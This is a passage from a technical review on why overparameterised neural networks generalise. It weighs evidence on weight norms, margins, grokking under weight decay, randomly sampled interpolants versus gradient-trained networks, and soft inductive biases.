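Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large comparison. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. The combinations gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second data set, photographs of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training at a cross-entropy of about 0.01 so that differences in fit would not distort the comparison.

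They then tested more than 40 measures with Kendall's τ, which compares networks in pairs. It is +1 if the network with the higher value always has the larger generalisation gap, −1 if it always has the smaller one, and 0 if there is no relation. Because depth alone could produce a high τ, they also computed τ while varying one setting at a time and averaged the results:

| Measure | τ, all networks | τ, one setting at a time |
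|---|---|---|
| Norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Bound based on the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Remaining training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |

A τ of 0.073 means that the network with the larger norm had the larger gap in about 54% of pairs. Even the small differences in training loss that remained after the stopping rule predicted the gap better. The spectral bound ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. Sharpness, which is high if small changes to the weights spoil the fit to the training data, predicted the gap best.

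The path norm was the most successful norm. To compute it, one multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, then adds up the products. Unlike ρ, it does not change when one scales up a hidden unit's incoming weights and scales down its outgoing weights to match. Much of its success came from depth, where its τ was 0.934. Its τ averaged about 0.21 over the other six settings.

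Premise 4 concerns interpolants of one network, so comparing different architectures does not test it fairly. When the architecture was held fixed, the norm of all the weights did somewhat better, with a τ of 0.24 for batch size, 0.19 for the optimiser, 0.17 for the learning rate and 0.12 for weight decay, but −0.52 for dropout. The low figure for weight decay is surprising, because weight decay acts directly on the norm. Ranking the networks by the weight-decay setting itself, in the order expected to help, gave a τ of 0.735. Weight decay therefore affected generalisation fairly reliably, but the resulting norm was a poor guide to that effect.

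Jiang and colleagues also warn that a change of setting can affect both the norm and the gap without one causing the other. Their example of a misleading comparison is between networks trained with different shares of random labels. Liao and colleagues had made a similar comparison, and Xu and colleagues' first test uses this design.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging because a theory can do well on average and still fail completely in some settings. They evaluated 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks that differed in width, depth, learning rate or training set size, and judged each measure by its worst setting. Each measure failed completely on at least one kind of change, predicting the wrong direction for the generalisation gap every time. Norm-based measures did better than the others when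 only the learning rate changed, which is again a comparison within one architecture. All the measures did poorly when width or depth changed.

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine (SVM) to explain how a norm can predict error without causing it. An SVM's error can be bounded by the norm of its weights, but multiplying the weights by ten after training doesn't change the error. The norm results from the interaction between the data and the SVM rule. Using the normalised margin removes the problem with rescaling, but it doesn't show that a large margin causes low error. Well-separated classes produce both, so the two can be correlated even if enlarging the margin on a given data set would not reduce the error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that empirical studies had found little evidence that norms and margins correlate well with generalisation.

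A later study found that the path norm can also be unreliable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained the convolutional network ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing, using training sets of different sizes:

- With SGD and momentum, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew.
- With Adam at the same learning rate, it was close to 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction.
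- With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude.

Test error barely differed between the three. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis varied the share of wrong labels. The same change in Adam's learning rate reversed the trend in the path norm.

Part of the reason may be that ResNet-50 rescales its activations between layers, so the size of many weights does not affect the output. Zhang and Louis prove that in networks whose output does not depend on the scale of the weights, two training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while the weights differ in size by orders of magnitude. Their results are evidence against the raw norm as a general predictor of test error, but they do not show whether reducing the norm of a given network, on given data, improves its predictions.

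### Grokking as an intervention on the norm

Grokking comes closer to answering that question. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks, such as predicting the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime number p. The network trains on some of the p² possible pairs and soon fits all of those training pairs, while its test accuracy stays near chance. Much later, test accuracy rises to nearly 100%. Since the network still fits the training data during this time, it must be moving from an interpolant that generalises badly to one that generalises well.

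Weight decay often determines when this happens. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of several strengths, for p = 97:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Steps needed | Squared norm after fitting the training data | Squared norm later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
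| 1 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5 | 0 | – | – | 232 |

At weight decays between 0.1 and 1, every run generalised and the squared norm fell by a factor of roughly seven to eleven. The norm was smallest at a weight decay of 5, but no run generalised there, apparently because the penalty prevented the network from fitting the training data at all. This does not contradict premise 4, which is about networks that fit the training data exactly.

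Boursier and colleagues proved that under weak weight decay, the weights drift slowly towards smaller norms. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives a reason for this drift. Near the set of weights with zero square loss, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set, so only weight decay moves the weights along it. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) equates this drift with grokking.

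Suppose a model with two weights, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is trained on the single example 1 + 1 = 2, starting from (−1, 1). The weights quickly reach (0, 2), which fit the example but do not give the correct sum in general. Weight decay then moves them slowly to about (1, 1), which do. But if the true rule were "double the second number", which also fits the example, (0, 2) would be correct and weight decay would make the model worse. Boursier and colleagues accordingly describe their theorem as a result about optimisation that does not by itself imply lower test loss.

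In modular addition, the small-norm solution generalises. Musat simulated a two-layer network learning addition modulo 37. At every step, the simulation sets the second layer to the smallest weights that fit the training pairs exactly, and it changes the first layer only to reduce the total norm. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. Since the fit to the training data never changed, the reduction in norm must have produced the improvement. This is the clearest evidence for premise 4 in a nonlinear network, though the task has an exact rule and no noise.

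Boursier and colleagues saw the same pattern in matrix completion. They observed half the entries of a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 and trained two factors from large initial weights with a weight decay of 0.001. The product of the factors soon fitted the observed entries but predicted the others badly. As the norm fell, the product approached the true matrix, and all but three of its singular values shrank towards zero.

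### Holding the norm fixed

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, intervened on the norm itself. They first trained small networks freely on addition modulo 59 and found that test accuracy rose when the norm had fallen to about 55. In new runs, they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value, beginning after the network had fitted the training data:

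| Norm, relative to the value in free training | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at all of these norms, but the time they needed grew roughly exponentially with the norm. No run at the highest norm generalised within 20,000 steps, so an experiment stopped at that point would have suggested that a large norm prevents generalisation. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely during training had little effect.

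A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking in these networks, which counts against the simplest version of the norm account but does not refute the margin version. Under a cross-entropy loss, a network with a fixed norm can still lower its loss by increasing its normalised margin, and a larger fixed norm leaves less loss to remove. This is an inference, and Truong and colleagues do not list the margin among the quantities they recorded.

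*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) instead attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, the size of each step relative to the size of the weights. A step of a given length changes the direction of small weights more than that of large ones, so weight decay, by shrinking the weights, would help by speeding up training, not by selecting simpler solutions. The paper reports that raising the effective learning rate could trigger grokking at any point in training. Truong and colleagues reply that raising their learning rate eightfold only about halved the grokking delay, whereas going from the highest to the lowest norm shortened it by a factor of 19. A change in effective learning rate alone would not produce so large a difference.

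How much a higher norm delays grokking depends on the architecture. In a small attention model without normalisation layers, raising the relative norm from 0.85 to 1.15 increased the delay about a hundredfold, from 718 steps to 73,966. With layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, holding part of the weights at a higher norm increased the delay by at most a factor of about two.

### Grokking without weight decay

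Runs without weight decay matter most for the original puzzle, because they show what gradient training does on its own. In the experiments above, the first interpolant that training reached predicted about as badly as guessing, and explicit weight decay usually produced the improvement. These experiments support premise 4 for these tasks, but they also show that training can fit the data long before any implicit bias leads it to a good solution.

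Grokking can still happen without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports it for modular addition and subtraction with Adam, while the Euclidean norm rose throughout training. Truong and colleagues cite a similar finding by Golechha on handwritten digits and film reviews. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which generalisation is delayed even without weight decay, and regularisation affects how long the delay lasts and whether the model can reach a given test performance. Boursier and colleagues report that earlier work on classification found a later, less sharp transition without weight decay.

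A network that generalises while its norm rises disproves the claim that the norm must fall first. It is weaker evidence against the MIT argument, which predicts that under exponential-type losses the weights grow while the normalised margin increases. A decisive test would measure that margin, using the norm that matches the optimiser.

The choice of norm matters here too. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights or on the nuclear norm. Networks still grokked on addition modulo 97, and the delay was longer for weaker penalties and lower learning rates. With the penalty on absolute weights, the Euclidean norm rose even as the network generalised. In a linear model whose true weights were mostly zero, the penalty on absolute weights led to the correct solution, but the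 Euclidean penalty never did. Notsawo and colleagues conclude that a penalty produces grokking when it favours a property that the correct solution has.

Even for one task and one architecture, a larger norm can go with faster generalisation. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes runs with an extra loss that organised the network's internal representations to match the task's true structure. The norm rose from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet the fastest run generalised 2.75 times as fast as the same network without the extra loss. Other runs with the extra loss stalled. When the experimenters forced training without the extra loss to follow the same sequence of norms, none of 15 runs generalised. The larger norm was harmful by itself, as Truong and colleagues' results would suggest, but better representations could more than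 compensate. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also used norm-matched runs, 30 in all, and found that a change in the network's representations, not in its norm, immediately preceded generalisation.

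## Do networks generalise without the bias of gradient descent?

One way to test premise 3, the claim that gradient training selects small-norm interpolants, is to find interpolants without using gradients. If these predicted as well as gradient-trained networks, this selection would not explain generalisation. In most experiments so far, randomly drawn interpolants predict much better than chance but worse than gradient-trained networks.

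### The volume argument

Guess and Check draws weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. It has no bias towards particular interpolants (networks that fit the training data), so it finds each kind in proportion to the volume that kind occupies in weight space. According to the *volume hypothesis*, interpolants that predict well occupy far more volume than those that predict badly, so almost any method that fits the data will find a good one.

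Linear models have no such advantage. In the earlier example with the input (3, 4) and target 5, we can draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep only near-exact fits. The weights we keep are about (0.6, 0.8) + z(0.8, −0.6), where z is also standard normal. These interpolants scatter around their average, which is the minimum-norm solution. If the true weights come from the same distribution, a random interpolant has twice the expected squared error of the minimum-norm one.

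In a neural network, many weight settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more such settings. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any value. A function that needs only a few hidden units therefore leaves many weights free.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the probability that SGD reaches a given function with the probability that a random network that fits the training data computes it. The two correlated closely, and a tiny fraction of functions dominated both. They concluded that SGD "is not itself the primary source of inductive bias". However, their estimates of the second probability rely on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, and test error can still differ even when the two probabilities correlate closely.

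*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a 2025 follow-up by Mingard's group, which found that a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. This preference for simple functions weakened, and generalisation suffered, when the group made the networks more chaotic, so that small changes to an input greatly changed the output. The preference therefore depends on how one draws the weights as well as on the architecture.

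Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether an interpolant predicts well depends on the target, so the training data alone cannot determine how much volume the interpolants that predict well occupy. On their view, these interpolants occupy a large volume because networks are biased towards simple functions and the target is simple.

### A theorem about random interpolants

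Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this idea for two-class classification in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. Their coauthors Soudry and Srebro also worked on the margin theorem for gradient descent. The proof assumes that a narrow "teacher" network produced the labels without noise, and that the wider "student" network has the same depth. Each student weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

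Let p be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random interpolant has a test error below ε if the number of training examples N exceeds

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

In the proof, the guesses are a list drawn before anyone sees the data. A copy of the teacher appears after about 1/p guesses on average, and it always fits the data, so the search ends there at the latest. A guess with test error of at least ε fits all N examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Once εN is well above ln(1/p), probably none of the roughly 1/p guesses has test error that high and still fits the data.

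Suppose the student has one hidden layer and no biases. Let d be the number of inputs, k the number of hidden units in the student and k* the number in the teacher. The student copies the teacher if k* of its units have the teacher's weights and all its other units have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes dk* + k weights and leaves the rest free, so p is at least Q^(−(dk* + k)).

With 784 inputs, 10 teacher units, 1,000 student units and 256 possible values per weight, this fixes 8,840 of the student's 785,000 weights. Guaranteeing a test error below 10% then requires about 490,000 examples, compared with 44 million if every weight counted. Doubling the student's width raises the requirement by only 11%. But with 60,000 examples, the size of the MNIST training set, the theorem guarantees only an error below 82%, which is useless because guessing gives an error of 50%.

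Unlike bounds that count weights, the theorem distinguishes true labels from random ones, because a narrow network generally cannot produce random labels. The theorem therefore needs the labels to be ones that a small teacher network can produce. This is similar to the condition missing from premise 5, that the data have a small-norm interpolant.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extend the result to continuous weights and to students deeper than the teacher, and they allow some training labels to be wrong. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly that share times the student's width. For a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, this is 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the bound is uninformative for networks of that size.

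### The guessing experiments

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried Guess and Check on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and used 2 to 32 training examples from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They report test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used local searches without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time, and again found similar test accuracy. In slides on the paper, they acknowledge that these searches do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

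In their main comparison, Chiang and colleagues considered only networks with similar losses after normalising the weights, as Liao and colleagues had done. This is a problem because a low normalised loss goes with a large normalised margin, so the grouping removes the advantage that premise 3 attributes to gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues concede in their slides that SGD would do much better without the grouping.

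Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. With initial weights between −1 and 1, the network's outputs are so large that the loss is tiny as soon as every example is correct. SGD then has almost no gradient left and stops with a small margin. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 LeNets by each method, using 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7:

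| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| SGD, initial weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard initialisation | 96.3% |

Changing the scale of the weights does not help Guess and Check, because it does not change any predicted class. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from interpolants that guessing had found, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. These networks already fitted the training data, so SGD must have moved them to interpolants that generalise better. This is strong evidence that gradient training selects among interpolants, at least when data are scarce.

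Making the networks wider improved SGD's test accuracy and margins but had little effect on guessing. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Extra depth made guessing worse and left SGD unchanged or worse, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They caution that depth may help with more data.

These experiments are small because guessing quickly becomes infeasible as the number of examples grows. If a guess has an even chance of classifying each example correctly, independently of the other examples, it takes about 65,000 guesses on average to classify all 16 examples correctly and about four billion for 32.

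### Larger training sets

Pakman and colleagues reached 600 examples by estimating volumes instead of waiting for a lucky guess. They used convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. From the visits, it estimates how many networks have each combination. They compared the most common test accuracy among interpolants with that of networks trained by a gradient method for binary weights. These are the results for their smallest network, with full-batch training; Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing:

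| Data | Training examples | Random interpolant | Gradient training | Gap (points) | Ratio of test errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

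Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. The gap in test error does shrink in percentage points, but on MNIST the random interpolant's error rises from 1.7 to 2.2 times that of the trained network, so it is unclear whether the advantage would disappear with more data.

Some studies find no advantage for gradient training. Pakman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that used larger training sets and sampled networks with a method from molecular dynamics. In many tasks, typical low-loss networks predicted as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD, or better, though in one task this no longer held for wide networks. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had earlier found that typical interpolants of a small network had very high test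 accuracy on points on a spiral.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared sampled and trained networks on modular arithmetic. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, compared with about 75% for the networks trained with AdamW. The sampled networks' weight matrices had higher effective rank, so low rank is not a reliable sign of a good solution either.

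### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that Guess and Check can do no better than ignoring the training data. They studied the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, using a product of random factors. As the factors become wider, the entries of the product behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. By contrast, gradient descent from small weights provably recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear case.

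Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1, because one singular value becomes much larger than the rest. So if the true matrix has rank 1, guessing recovers it almost perfectly at large depth. In experiments on 5×5 matrices with 15 measurements, guessing improved with depth and got worse with width.

The failure at large width does not contradict Buzaglo and colleagues. The N they require also grows with the student's width, though slowly, so their result does not cover a network that keeps widening while the training set stays fixed. But these findings do not give a simple rule about architecture. Depth hurt guessing in Peleg and Hein's experiments and helps it here, while width helped random interpolants in Pakman and colleagues' experiments. The theorem on width excludes ReLU networks, and the theorem on depth covers only linear ones.

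### Steering training into bad interpolants

Gradient training does not always find good interpolants. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes an experiment that added wrongly labelled examples to the training set. The resulting minima occupied much less volume than those from ordinary training, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Training found them only because the experimenters had changed the loss.

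The networks that Liao and colleagues pretrained on shuffled labels are a cleaner case, because they ended at worse interpolants even after training on correct labels. Their starting point would not have mattered if SGD sampled interpolants by volume, or if its implicit bias were strong enough to find the best interpolant from anywhere.

### Generalisation without a regulariser

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, questioned whether an algorithm needs a describable preference to generalise. They studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on convex losses, where a classical result guarantees low expected loss on new data after one pass through enough examples. They constructed a problem in which no single function, fixed independently of the data distribution, can explain which solution SGD reaches. In a second problem, even a function tailored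 to the distribution cannot explain the solution if the function is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) or belongs to a broad class based on norms.

A simpler example illustrates the first kind of failure. A model has two weights and two kinds of training example, with losses (1 − w₁ − w₂)² and (0.8 − w₁)². Each loss is zero when the expression in its brackets is negative. Both weights start at zero, and training takes very small steps.

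If the first kind of example is far more common, the weights move quickly to about (0.5, 0.5) and then slowly to (0.8, 0.5). If the second kind is far more common, the weights move to about (0.8, 0) and then to (0.9, 0.1). Both end points fit both kinds of example perfectly, so any function that training minimises in both cases must have the same value at both end points. Neither is the minimum-norm solution, which is (0.8, 0.2).

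Dauber and colleagues' result concerns specially constructed problems and does not contradict the margin theorems for exponential-type losses. The classical guarantee also depends on a norm, since it is stronger when a good solution lies close to the starting point. A small norm can therefore help explain why SGD generalises even when SGD does not minimise the norm.

### Soft preferences for simplicity

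In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) argues that overparameterised networks need no special theory. A model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still generalise if it favours simple solutions that fit the data. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on which functions the model can represent.

Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each term that increases with the term's degree. It can fit simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise. Without the penalty, the polynomial is not biased towards simple curves.

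An older bound makes the argument precise. Before seeing the data, give each possible function h a probability P(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

expected error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose a network fits 50,000 examples and compresses to 1,000 bytes, and that each additional bit halves a function's probability. With δ = 5%, its expected error is at most 24%. For the small Inception network, stored without compression at 32 bits per weight, the bound is about 19, which is useless. What matters is how simple the trained network is, not how many weights it has.

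This framework covers the volume argument, with P(h) as the probability that a random network computes h. It is also compatible with the norm account, because a preference for small weights is one kind of soft bias. But the bound does not explain why training finds a compressible network, which is the question premise 3 is meant to answer.

### Three readings of the norm claim

The random interpolants refute the claim that norm selection is *necessary* for generalisation. Pakman and colleagues restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so all settings of a given network had the same norm. A typical interpolant still classified 75% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Gradient training did better, so this result does not show that networks could reach their usual accuracy without norm selection.

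An interpolant found without gradients can also have a small norm. For example, Bapu and colleagues construct one using the pseudoinverse, which is also used to find the minimum-norm solution in least squares. Such cases are evidence that networks can generalise without gradient descent, but not that they can generalise without a small norm.

The claim that a small norm is *sufficient* also fails, because minimum-norm interpolants can predict badly even in linear regression.

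The guessing experiments give some support to the remaining reading, that norm selection is one contributor to generalisation. Chiang and colleagues found that, among guessed networks that all fitted the training data, those with lower normalised loss predicted better. Guessing uses no gradients, so this evidence for premise 4 does not depend on the optimiser. However, margin cannot explain the whole difference between SGD and guessed networks. When Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after one epoch, its networks had normalised losses similar to those of guessed networks, but the SGD networks still predicted better at the same normalised loss.
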